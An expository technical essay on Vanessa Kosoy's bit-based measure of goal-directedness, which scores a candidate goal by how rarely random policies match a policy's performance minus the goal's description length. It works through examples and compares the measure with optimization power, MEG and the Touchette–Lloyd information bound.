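# Scoring a goal by how far a policy beats random policies on it

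## Why any behaviour can be said to pursue some goal

Most of decision theory starts from a goal and works out what an agent with that goal should do. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), has worked on the reverse problem of telling from behaviour alone whether it pursues a goal, and which one. Her answer, developed between 2020 and 2023, is to give each candidate goal a score in bits. The less often random behaviour would serve the goal at least as well as the observed behaviour does, the higher the score. She then subtracts the length, also in bits, of the shortest description of the goal.

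The score needs the subtraction because, for any behaviour, one can write down a goal that the behaviour serves perfectly, and no other goal can beat it on the first half of the score. Much of the theory is about preventing such tailored goals from scoring highest.

### The vocabulary, with a heater

Suppose a controller runs a heater for three hours. Each hour it switches the heater on or off, and then a thermometer reads warm or cold.

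A **history** is the record of actions and observations so far, for instance "on, cold, on, warm". A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every history. The ordinary thermostat is one: on in the first hour, then on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. There are more policies than one might expect. The controller can face one empty history, four histories of one hour and sixteen of two hours, which makes 21 situations with two choices in each, so 2²¹ policies, or about 2.1 million. Hardly any of them follow a pattern that anyone would bother to name. (Some policies also toss coins. Unless the text mentions chance, the policies here don't.)

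A **goal**, or utility function, assigns a number to each complete history, with higher numbers being better. "The number of warm readings" is a goal. An **environment prior** is a probability distribution over how the world responds. For example, a warm reading might follow "on" 90% of the time and "off" 20% of the time, whatever happened earlier. Together, the goal and prior determine each policy's **expected utility**, the probability-weighted average of the goal over the histories the policy might lead to. Leaving the heater on throughout yields 2.7 expected warm readings, and leaving it off yields 0.6. The thermostat yields about 1.9, so if it is maximizing any goal, that goal isn't the number of warm readings.

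The **baseline distribution** is the probability distribution from which the random policies are drawn. A uniform baseline makes every policy equally likely, which for the heater amounts to tossing a fair coin in each of the 21 situations. A simplicity baseline gives each policy a probability of roughly 2 to the minus its description length, so "always on" is far more likely than any particular patternless table of a million entries.

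The **description length** of an object, written K and also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A million alternations of "on" and "off" have a very short description, since a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. For a goal, the program takes a history as input and returns the goal's value.

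The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for any one complicated goal. Description length is still not arbitrary, because programs can be translated between languages. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits to write in language A, then attaching it to any B-program of n bits gives an A-program of n + c bits. An object's description length in A therefore exceeds its description length in B by at most c, which is the same for every object. An interpreter in the other direction gives the matching bound, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

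In a small example, the constant can still be larger than the differences in description length. For a three-hour heater, where a table of 21 bits specifies any policy, comparing description lengths is almost meaningless. A change of language may reverse the order of two goals that differ by five bits, but no ordinary change will do so if they differ by five million. Kosoy made the same point in 2020, saying that a crisp definition requires considering what happens as the complexity of something goes to infinity.

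### A goal for every policy

The obvious first definition of goal-directed behaviour is that the policy maximises the expected utility of some goal. Every policy meets it.

The policy "on, off, on, regardless of the readings" has no apparent purpose, but it is optimal for a goal worth 1 if the three actions in the history were on, off, on, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 with certainty under every environment prior, and no policy can earn more. We can construct such a goal for any policy by assigning 1 to a complete history if it is exactly what the policy would have produced in response to those observations, and 0 to every other history. This is the **history-indicator goal** of the policy.

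*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the construction for a different purpose. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent on it, and they wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H isn't empty, they reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. Any optimal policy then stays in H with probability 1. They call the example trivial and add that whether a real reward model could represent or learn such a function is a separate question.

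The argument does not require the histories in H to be good. If H contains only the histories that one given policy would produce, the agent earns its reward only for as long as it has done exactly what that policy would do. One reader raised this as an objection in reply to Kosoy's first note on the subject, because it seemed to turn every policy into a reward-maximiser by wrapping a few extra lines of code around it.

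The words "for as long as" matter when an action can end the run. Suppose the reward were 1 for each step on which the agent's action matches the policy's, regardless of earlier steps, and suppose the policy does something in its second hour that ends the run. An agent maximising this reward would do better to avoid that one action, because it would lose the reward for one step and collect more over the many steps it gained. If the reward instead stops for good at the first departure, the agent gains nothing by departing, because it loses the reward for that step and all later ones. When runs never end, either version works.

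*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves in two lines that every policy is optimal for some reward in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the policy looks only at the current state of the world. The proof gives a reward of 0 to any action that the policy might take in that state and −1 to any other. The policy never incurs a penalty, so it is optimal, and if it involves no chance, it is the only optimal policy. If it does involve chance, any other policy that avoids the same actions is optimal too. For example, a controller that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin every hour might take either at any time, so every action gets a reward of 0 and every policy is optimal.

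The claim that a policy "maximises some goal" can be empty in two ways. One is the constant goal, which every policy maximises because it has the same value on every history. Comparison with random policies rules this out, because random policies always do just as well and the constant goal scores zero bits. The history-indicator goal is harder to rule out, because hardly anything except the policy itself maximises it, as we would hope of a real goal.

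The same point comes up in arguments about advanced AI. Coherence arguments hold that an agent must act as though it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit its choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, following Rohin Shah, argues that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Coherence alone therefore doesn't prove that capable agents will pursue goals in the everyday sense.

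One reply is that these aren't goals in the intended sense, because a goal should depend on how things turn out and not on the path that led there. Under this restriction, if the heater's goal depends only on the last reading, someone who wants that reading to be warm should always switch the heater on in the third hour, and someone who wants it to be cold should always switch it off. The thermostat does one or the other depending on the previous reading, so it is optimal only for someone who doesn't care what the last reading is. But the restriction also excludes goals that people clearly have, such as keeping a promise, which is a fact about the path. And it requires someone to decide beforehand which features of the world count as outcomes.

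It wouldn't close the other loophole Kosoy noted either, which is that a contrived environment prior can make a pointless policy optimal even for a sensible goal. Suppose the goal is still warm readings, but under the prior the sequence on, off, on warms the room every hour and any departure from it leaves the room cold for good. The pointless policy is then an optimal way of keeping warm. Any definition that lets the theorist pick the prior freely has to penalize contrived priors as well as contrived goals.

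### From optimization power to the net score

Earlier versions of both halves of Kosoy's score appear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October 2008). Yudkowsky proposed to measure how strongly a process steers the world by counting the possible outcomes that the process ranks at least as high as the one that came about. Dividing this count by the number of all possible outcomes and taking the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal gives a number of bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target, for example, comes to about 20 bits. The post is mostly about outcomes, but Yudkowsky briefly applies the idea to plans, describing a plan whose expected utility is improbably high relative to a measure over all possible plans. Replacing "plan" with "policy" gives the first half of Kosoy's score.

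The post also gives a small example of the difficulty with indicator goals. If you flip a coin 30 times and get a random-looking string, how do you know that no mind wanted exactly that string? Yudkowsky's answer borrows from the minimum message length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes some bits, and the description is justified only if it shortens the account of everything else by more than that. Describing a desire for precisely those 30 flips would take about 30 bits, so the account gets no shorter. The post doesn't give a formula for this.

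Kosoy first attempted such a measure in a note that seems to date from 6 May 2020, under the name "goal-directed intelligence". She begins by observing that being optimal for some goal and some prior is an empty condition, since every policy meets it. She then defines a policy as having goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a goal and an environment prior such that every policy with at least as much expected utility is more complex than the goal and prior together by at least g. This definition already involves a subtraction, of the complexity of the goal and prior from the complexity a policy needs to do this well. Complexity in that note also included the time and memory a computation needs, though Kosoy soon added that the definition makes sense without them. She also observed that, with the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power applied to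 policies instead of outcomes.

On 30 November 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent is one of the programs that the universe runs and has no privileged position outside it. They defined an agent's intelligence as minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy from the baseline does at least as well as the agent's own. This is the **agency term**, written g from here on. The 2021 definition used g alone, without the earlier subtraction, because it takes the goal as given. A penalty for complicated goals is necessary only when someone has to search for the goal.

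PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the alignment protocol that Kosoy proposed in 2022, involves such a search. She later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and then Computational Superimitation. Under the protocol, an AI has to identify its user among the programs running in the world, infer the user's goal, and act on it. *PreDCA*, a written account of one of her talks, gives the rule of inference. The probability that an agent has a goal U is proportional to 2 to the minus K(U), where K(U) is the description length of U, divided by the probability that a random policy does at least as well on U as the agent. The base-2 logarithm of the goal's probability is therefore the agency term minus the description length, plus a constant that is the same for all goals. The protocol also uses this difference to measure how much of an agent a program is. *PreDCA* gives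 a table as an example of what subtracting the description length should exclude. The table is extremely good at being the exact table it is, but stating that goal would take an enormous description.

In 2023 Kosoy turned the idea into a general measure of policies, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (**ADAM**). It takes the highest value over all pairs of goal and environment prior, with a penalty for the description length of both, which closes the loophole about priors. The version she slightly preferred uses the length of the shortest program for a policy that does as well, like the 2020 note, instead of drawing random policies. She also gave a variant with random draws, and whether the two versions agree up to a constant was an open problem when she wrote.

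For a single goal and a fixed environment prior, then, the **net score** is the number of bits of rarity in doing as well as the policy does, minus the number of bits it takes to state the goal:

$$\text{net score}(\pi, U) \;=\; \underbrace{-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\,\big]}_{\text{agency term } g} \;-\; K(U)$$

Here π is the observed policy, U the candidate goal, π′ a random policy from the baseline distribution ξ, and E the expected utility under the environment prior.

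## How rarely a random policy does as well

We compute the agency term g, the first half of the net score, for one goal at a time, with the prior and the baseline fixed. We first calculate the expected utility of the observed policy π. We then find the share of baseline policies whose expected utility is at least as high, weighting each policy by its probability in the baseline. The agency term is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share. If one baseline policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π, g is 10 bits, and each additional bit halves the share.

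*PreDCA* gives the correct formula for this calculation but mistakenly describes the probability in words as that of a random policy doing worse. The logarithm of that probability would give a nearly unbeatable policy a score close to zero, because nearly every random policy does worse than it.

### Forty presses

Suppose a machine has a "yes" button and a "no" button, and a controller makes 40 presses, choosing either button each time. The machine shows the controller nothing between presses, so a policy is a list of 40 answers. There are 2⁴⁰ such lists, about 1.1 trillion, and a uniform baseline makes them equally likely. The goal's utility is the number of presses that match a fixed pattern. A given policy always makes the same presses, so its expected utility is its number of matches.

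Only one policy matches all 40 presses. Its share of the baseline is 2⁻⁴⁰, so g is 40 bits.

With 36 matches, the policies that do at least as well have four misses or fewer. One policy has no misses, 40 have one, 780 have two, 9,880 have three and 91,390 have four, for a total of 102,091. The base-2 logarithm of that total is about 16.6, so g is about 40 − 16.6 = 23.4 bits. With 30 matches, about 1.22 billion policies do at least as well, which is one in 900, and g is about 9.8 bits.

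The first miss is the most expensive. It takes g from 40 to 34.6 bits, because 41 policies now do at least as well instead of one. Going from 30 matches to 29 costs only 1.5 bits. At 20 matches, the average for coin tossing, 56% of policies do at least as well and g is 0.8 bits. A policy with no matches at all scores zero, even though it follows the pattern as closely as the perfect policy does, only in reverse. It would score 40 bits on the goal of missing as often as possible. (The net score would also charge for describing the pattern, which might take a few bits or nearly all 40.)

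### The heater again

Observations make the counting a little harder, because a policy then includes instructions for situations it never reaches. The three-hour heater has 21 situations, and the goal is the number of warm readings. The best policy is to leave the heater on throughout. A controller that does this can face only 7 of the 21 situations, since the other 14 come after an "off". Its instructions for those 14 make no difference, so 2¹⁴ of the 2²¹ policies do equally well. This is one in 128, so g is 7 bits.

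The thermostat does much worse on this goal, with 1.9 expected warm readings. Out of every 128 policies, 47 do at least as well, so it scores 1.4 bits. Leaving the heater off scores zero bits, since every policy does at least as well.

### What follows from the definition

Any goal that the policy's actions cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather, scores zero like the constant goal, because all policies tie.

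The formula uses expected utilities only to compare policies. Doubling the goal or adding seven to it changes none of these comparisons, so g stays the same. In the 40-press example, squaring the number of matches also leaves g unchanged, because each policy leads to one certain result and squaring keeps the results in order.

Squaring the points can change a policy's score when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the baseline contains two equally likely policies. The cautious one always earns 5 points, and the risky one earns 0 or 9 with equal probability, averaging 4.5. Half the baseline (the cautious policy itself) does at least as well as the cautious policy, so that policy scores 1 bit. If the points are squared, the cautious policy gets 25 and the risky one averages 40.5. Both policies now do at least as well as the cautious one, so its score drops to zero bits. In a discussion of whether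 behaviour determines a goal, a reader of Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, suggested that a goal and a strictly increasing function of it should be interchangeable because they have the same maxima. Kosoy answered that they aren't, because the change alters expected values.

The share of random policies that do at least as well as a given policy includes the policy itself, so it can't be smaller than that policy's probability in the baseline. The ceiling on g is therefore minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. For the 40 presses the ceiling is 40 bits, and the perfect policy reaches it. For the heater the ceiling is 21 bits, but no policy scores above 7 bits on warm readings, because so many policies tie. With a simplicity baseline, the ceiling is roughly the policy's description length.

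If we choose the goal in advance, a random policy from the baseline has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of scoring k bits or more. For a score of g bits, 2⁻ᵍ is a p-value, the probability that a random policy would do at least as well. The bound also implies that random policies score at most 1.44 bits on average, so the thermostat's 1.4 bits are not evidence that it is trying to keep the room warm.

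The guarantee fails if someone picks the goal after seeing the policy. For example, anyone can take the pattern of a policy's 40 presses and make it the goal, and the policy will then score 40 bits. Kosoy conjectured in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that most random policies will still not be agentic by ADAM, which lowers the score for goals that take longer to describe.

### Estimating it, and choosing the actions

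One could estimate g by drawing random policies and counting how many do as well. On average it takes 2^g draws to find the first one. That means 900 draws for the policy with 30 matches, about 10.8 million for the one with 36, and 1.1 trillion for the perfect one, which would take almost 13 days at a million draws a second. Estimating the share of policies that do as well to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred times as many draws. If none of a million draws does as well, we learn only that g is probably above 18 bits or so. In a realistic environment, each draw also requires estimating the policy's expected utility, which may take many simulated runs.

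So naive sampling works for unimpressive policies but fails for the interesting ones. We didn't need to sample with the 40 presses because we could count policies by their number of misses, but there is no such shortcut in general.

A more basic difficulty is that g depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the pattern is "yes" 40 times, and the controller answers "yes" by turning on two switches together, while any other setting means "no". A random setting now gives "yes" only a quarter of the time, so each correct answer is worth 2 bits and the perfect policy scores 80, even though it gives the same answers as before. If we described the controller's actions as thousands of tiny motor commands, random policies would hardly ever press a button, and g would be enormous for any controller that pressed one. A simplicity baseline reduces this problem, because short programs produce regular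 sequences of commands much more often than coin tosses do, but somebody still has to decide where to draw the boundary between the controller and the machine.

### When the agent is a program

Kosoy and Appel's physicalist theory of 2021 is meant to do without that decision. Its hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. Definition 1.6 in their account states the agency term for an agent that is a program G:

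$$g(G \mid \xi;\zeta,L) := -\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta) \le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\,\big]$$

G* is the policy that the program implements, and ⌜G⌝ is its source code. As before, ξ is the baseline and ζ is the prior over hypotheses. L is a loss function, so lower is better and the inequality is reversed. L_pol is the expected loss if the program with code G behaved like the policy π. We imagine replacing the program's outputs with those of a random policy, wherever in the universe the program is running, and ask how often the outcome would be at least as good.

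This requires a way of telling which programs the universe is running. *PreDCA* explains the idea with a test for prime numbers, which returns "true" for the prime 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1. If the world would look different had the test returned "false", then something in the world is running the test on that number. Asking the same question about an agent's program locates the agent, without anyone first having to separate it from its environment.

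Someone could run a copy of the program on a false history, in which it "remembers" actions it would never have taken. Kosoy and Appel therefore also limit the definition, holding the program responsible for its action on a given history only if the universe has actually run it on all the earlier steps. Otherwise an agent could never trust its memory, so it couldn't learn.

The loss also differs in two ways. It can refer to the program itself, which distinguishes an agent that wants to be happy from one that wants Alice to be happy. The theory also represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, so L_pol is the highest expected loss over the set.

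The drawback is that the theory allows only goals whose loss never goes up when the universe runs more computations. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad, however miserable the copy. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. They list several possible responses, from treating it as a fault in the formalism to accepting it, and don't settle on one.

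They also found no obvious counterpart to an ideal agent. In this setting g cannot be infinite, although they expected a version with an unlimited time horizon to contain agents with arbitrarily high finite g.

### Ranking outcomes instead of policies

Yudkowsky's optimization power counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. For the 40 presses, counting policies gives the same result as counting outcomes, because each policy has exactly one outcome and we treat them all as equally likely.

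The two measures differ when an outcome is due to luck. Someone who picks one of a million lottery numbers and wins has reached a one-in-a-million outcome, which counts as about 20 bits of optimization power. But every policy for picking a number had the same expected winnings, so the agency term is zero. The agency term is also zero when the outcome would have happened anyway. If a room gets warm in July whatever the controller does, all policies do equally well, even if only a small fraction of conceivable rooms are warm.

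The other difference is that optimization power depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 8, 9 and 10 points. Reaching the best scores 2 bits, but reaching the one worth 8 points scores only 0.4 bits, because three of the four outcomes are at least that good. A policy that gets 8 points for certain therefore scores 0.4 bits, while one that gets 10 or 0 with equal probability averages 1 bit, even though its expected utility is only 5. The agency term ranks policies by expected utility, so the certain 8 points can never score below the gamble.

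That seems like the right choice if the aim is to find an agent's goal, since the theory is about agents that maximise expected utility. But g requires numerical utilities, a prior and a distribution over policies, whereas optimization power requires only an ordering of outcomes and a measure over them.

### Predicting the actions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

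For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve on the goal, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it to predict the agent's actions. These policies range from one that pursues the goal perfectly, through one that acts at random, to one that avoids the goal as much as possible. MEG is the average log probability that the best of these predictions assigns to the observed actions, minus the log probability from guessing uniformly.

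MacDermott and colleagues' first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that always does has a MEG of 0.69. They use natural logarithms, so in bits these values are about 0.28 and 1.

Unlike MEG, the agency term uses a distribution over policies as a baseline, and the scores depend on which distribution we choose. There are four deterministic policies: going towards the cheese, going away from it, always going left and always going right. Only the first does at least as well as either mouse, so both mice score 2 bits if the baseline is uniform over the four. Suppose that instead, for each position of the cheese, we draw the probability of going towards it uniformly between 0 and 1. Then 8% of random mice do at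 least as well as the 80% mouse, which scores 3.6 bits. The perfect mouse scores infinity, because the probability of drawing a mouse that never errs is zero.

On the 40 presses the two measures are surprisingly close for policies that do better than average:

| Matches out of 40 | Agency term g (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 36 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
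| 10 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |

For 36 matches, the best prediction gives each press a 90% chance of matching, which gains 0.53 bits per press over guessing. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often coin tosses stray far from their average, implies that g is at least as large as the total gain over all presses whenever the policy has 20 matches or more.

MEG and the agency term differ in the bottom half of the table. MEG scores avoiding a goal as highly as achieving it, because a policy that misses every press is just as predictable from the pattern as one that makes every press. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest that anyone who wants to avoid it could make MEG negative for policies that do worse than random. Inferring what someone wants requires distinguishing achievement from avoidance, which the agency term already does.

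They also prove that MEG doesn't change if we multiply the goal by any nonzero number or add a constant, and that it is zero for a policy that acts uniformly at random and for a goal that the actions can't affect. The agency term is also zero for a goal that the actions can't affect. It doesn't change if we add a constant or multiply by a positive number, but it can change if we multiply by a negative number, because that reverses the ranking of policies. Unlike MEG, it isn't zero for a policy that presses at random, which still gets its 0.8 bits because it ties with some of the policies in the baseline.

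The two measures also weigh rare situations differently. Suppose the cheese is on the left 99.9% of the time. A mouse that always goes left has a MEG of 0.99 bits, almost the same as a perfect mouse, because MEG averages over the situations that actually arise. The agency term (with the four-policy baseline) is 1 bit for this mouse and 2 for the perfect mouse, because the perfect mouse does strictly better, however slightly. One could argue for either measure. Behaviour in rare situations often reveals a goal, but a difference of a thousandth in success is also easy to produce by accident.

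### How much an optimiser has to know

Neither measure directly shows whether a policy uses information about its environment. The perfect policy for the 40 presses scores 40 bits on both without observing anything. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem in 2004 that does concern information, and several recent explanations and extensions of it address what we can conclude about a system from its success at steering the world.

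The set-up has one step. The environment starts in a random state X, the policy takes an action A that may depend on X, and the environment ends in a state Y. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits by which learning the action reduces our uncertainty about the initial state. A policy is blind if this number is zero. The theorem limits how much any policy can reduce entropy:

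$$H(X) - H(Y) \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

Here ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution. Every bit of reduction beyond that requires at least one bit of mutual information.

When the policy takes one particular action, it does the same thing every time, as a blind policy would, so entropy over those occasions falls by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind, where "|A" means "once we know the action". Knowing the action can't increase our uncertainty on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X) − H(Y) is at most ΔH_blind plus H(X) − H(X|A), which is the mutual information between X and A. *Proof Explained*, which walks through the argument, interprets the result as a selection theorem: if we observe or select for a policy that reduces entropy by more than a blind one could,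 it must have information about its environment.

For example, suppose 40 lamps are each on or off at random, and a controller sees them all and can flip any of them. Flipping a fixed set of lamps only rearranges the possibilities, so a blind policy can't reduce entropy. A controller that always turns every lamp off removes 40 bits of entropy, so it needs 40 bits of mutual information. *Do-Divergence* reaches a similar conclusion about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and sorts them into one half of a container. To sort n molecules, the demon's actions must have at least n bits of mutual information with its observations.

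With a uniform baseline, the agency term g for the lamp controller is 40 × 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 44 trillion, while MEG is 40 bits. The agency term is this large because a policy specifies a set of flips for each of the 2⁴⁰ arrangements of the lamps, and a random policy has to get every one of them right to do as well. So g can be a trillion times the information a policy needs, and it can be positive when the policy needs none, as with the button presses. Although both quantities are in bits, g measures how rarely a random policy does as well, which depends on how many situations a policy has to cover.

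A weakness of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem is that low entropy needn't be anyone's goal. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone has to go out dressed for the weather. They can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home, and the outcome is either success or failure. Staying at home always leads to failure, so the outcome has zero entropy. A blind policy can therefore remove the whole bit of uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't imply that a person who dresses correctly every day knows anything about the weather.

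A 2026 generalisation deals with this by comparing the outcomes with a goal distribution. A policy's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the goal and the outcomes the policy produces in each state, averaged over the states. When the goal is certain success, the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of succeeding. Someone who can't see the weather does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella. This succeeds half the time in either weather, so the loss is 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella gives an infinite loss, because it never succeeds on a dry day. The generalisation shows that a policy with zero loss must have at least as much mutual information with the environment as the smallest loss achievable with no mutual information. The person who always dresses correctly therefore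 has at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

If a policy sometimes fails, the bound includes a correction term, so the policy's information may be somewhat less than the reduction in loss. A simple iterative procedure converges on the smallest uninformed loss, with a known limit on the error at each step, as long as each outcome the goal calls for can be achieved by some action. The blind term in the original theorem is harder to compute because it requires a search over all initial distributions.

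## What subtracting the goal's description length does

The net score of a policy π on a goal U is g(π|U) − K(U). Each bit of g halves the share of baseline policies that do as well, so a longer description raises the net score only if it cuts that share by more than half for every bit it adds.

Suppose the controller with the "yes" and "no" buttons answers "no" on presses 10, 20, 30 and 40, and also on press 17 for no apparent reason. It answers "yes" on all the others. The table compares four goals we might ascribe to it, using a uniform baseline. The description lengths are invented, and for goals this short the real lengths would depend heavily on the programming language.

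| Goal | g (bits) | K (bits) | Net score | Odds in favour of the "every tenth" goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many "yes" presses as possible | 20.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 290 to 1 |
| "No" on every tenth press, "yes" on the rest | 34.6 | 16 | 18.6 | |
| "Yes" on the odd-numbered presses | 15.6 | 13 | 2.6 | 67,000 to 1 |
| The constant goal | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3.3 million to 1 |

If the goal is simply to press "yes", 760,099 policies do at least as well as the controller, but only 41 do if the goal is to press "no" on every tenth press and "yes" on the rest. The extra clause adds 6 bits to the goal's description and 14 bits to the agency term. A constant goal, which scores every policy the same, can't explain anything, but its description is so short that the best net score over all goals is never far below zero for any policy.

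### Odds between goals

The odds in the table come from the rule of inference in *PreDCA*:

$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\big]}\;=\;2^{\,g(\pi|U)-K(U)}$$

A lead of k bits in net score therefore means odds of 2ᵏ to 1. A 1-bit lead gives odds of 2 to 1, and a 10-bit lead gives about 1,000 to 1. If the four goals in the table were the only candidates, the "every tenth" goal would have a probability of 99.7%.

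There are infinitely many candidate goals, so the weights can serve as probabilities only if their total is finite. Description length can be measured with **self-delimiting** programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The factors 2^−K(U) therefore add up to at most 1 over all goals. If the baseline gives the policy some positive probability, g also has a ceiling, so the total weight is finite. The rule breaks down for a policy whose agency term is infinite.

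The odds compare goals as written, so two goals that express the same intention are counted separately. Doubling a goal, for example, leaves g unchanged but adds a few bits to the description, so the doubled goal gets its own, somewhat smaller probability. To find the probability that the controller "wants" a certain pattern, we have to add up the probabilities of all the goals that amount to wanting it.

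Kosoy called the rule her best guess after thinking about it briefly. She was fairly optimistic that some similar formula is correct, but far from confident that this one is. One way to check the rule is to see whether it follows from something more familiar.

### Describing a policy by way of its goal

*PreDCA* states the rule without deriving it. Here is one derivation, which isn't Kosoy's.

Compare two hypotheses about where the policy π came from. On the first, somebody drew it at random from the whole baseline. On the second, they drew it only from the baseline policies that do at least as well on U as π does. Call that group B. The second hypothesis makes π likelier by a factor of

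$$\frac{\xi(\pi)\,/\,\xi(B)}{\xi(\pi)}\;=\;\frac{1}{\xi(B)}\;=\;2^{\,g(\pi|U)}$$

where ξ(B) is the share of the baseline that B makes up. Bayes' rule multiplies such a factor by the probability we gave the hypothesis beforehand. If we give each goal a prior probability proportional to 2^−K(U), which favours simple goals, the result is Kosoy's rule.

The same calculation works with lengths instead of probabilities. Writing down the controller's 40 presses directly takes 40 bits. Stating the "every tenth" goal takes 16 bits, and specifying which of the 41 policies in B the controller has takes another 5.4. The total is 21.4 bits, a saving of 18.6, which equals the net score. Using the simple "yes" goal saves only 10.5 bits, because it takes 10 bits to state the goal and 19.5 to pick out one of 760,099 policies. Yudkowsky proposed this comparison in 2008 as a test of whether a desire is worth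 positing.

Neither version is quite legitimate, because B depends on π. We set the cut-off at 39 matches only after seeing that the controller had 39, and that cut-off makes π look more likely than any other would. Anyone decoding the shorter description would also need to know the cut-off, and specifying it can take up to 5.4 bits, since there are 41 possible numbers of matches.

A proper Bayesian calculation would spread prior probability over the cut-offs. If it is spread evenly, the evidence for the "every tenth" goal drops from 34.6 bits to 29.4. The simple "yes" goal also loses about 5 bits, so the gap between them barely changes. But a goal that distinguishes only success from failure has just two cut-offs and loses at most 1 bit. Kosoy's rule therefore gives goals with many levels a small unjustified advantage, which could decide a close comparison.

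Subtracting the goal's description length can't decide a lopsided comparison. Some goals have millions of possible cut-offs, but we only need to consider the top half of the baseline, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on. Rounding to one of these changes the score by at most 1 bit. If g can be as high as a million bits, specifying which cut-off we chose adds about 20 bits to the description, which is negligible when scores run to thousands of bits.

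### Paying for the search

For a goal chosen in advance, 2⁻ᵍ is a p-value. Someone who searches through goals until one fits is like a scientist who tests a million hypotheses and reports the best result. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to require a p-value a million times smaller, or 20 more bits. There are at most about a million goals with 20-bit descriptions, so subtracting 20 bits from such a goal's score makes the same correction.

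With self-delimiting programs, the correction covers all goals at once. **The probability that a policy drawn from the baseline gets a net score of t bits or more on at least one goal is at most 2⁻ᵗ.** The proof, which is also not Kosoy's, takes three steps.

1. Fix a goal and rank the policies by how well they do on it. A policy has an agency term of at least s bits exactly when it and all the policies at least as good make up no more than 2⁻ˢ of the baseline. Take the worst policy that meets this condition. All the others that meet it rank at least as high, so together they make up no more than 2⁻ˢ of the baseline. (If there are infinitely many policies and no worst one, a limit gives the same bound.)
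2. A net score of at least t on the goal U requires an agency term of at least K(U) + t. By the first step, this has a probability of at most 2^−K(U) × 2⁻ᵗ.
3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up over all goals gives

$$\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,g(\pi|U)-K(U)\ge t \text{ for some } U\,\big]\;\le\;2^{-t}\sum_U 2^{-K(U)}\;\le\;2^{-t}$$

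For the controller with the slip on press 17, the bound means that coin tossing would reach 18.6 bits, on this goal or any other, at most once in about 400,000 attempts. It also means that a random policy's best net score averages at most 1.44 bits, counting negative scores as zero. The same limit held for the average agency term on one goal chosen in advance, and the subtraction extends it to the best of all goals.

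The bound holds for any programming language, provided somebody chooses the language before looking at the policy. Otherwise, they could pick one in which a single symbol describes the goal that fits the policy.

A high score rules out only a random draw from the baseline, which may be weak evidence of a goal. Suppose the "yes" button is stuck, so the machine registers "yes" 40 times. With a uniform baseline and a 10-bit goal, the stuck button has a net score of 30 bits. Coin tossing would almost never produce this result, but nobody would conclude that the button has a goal. A simplicity baseline handles this case better because it produces "always yes" so often that the agency term can't be much more than the few bits needed to describe that policy, and the net score is close to zero. Kosoy and Appel recommend simplicity priors in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, both for the baseline and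 for the beliefs about the world.

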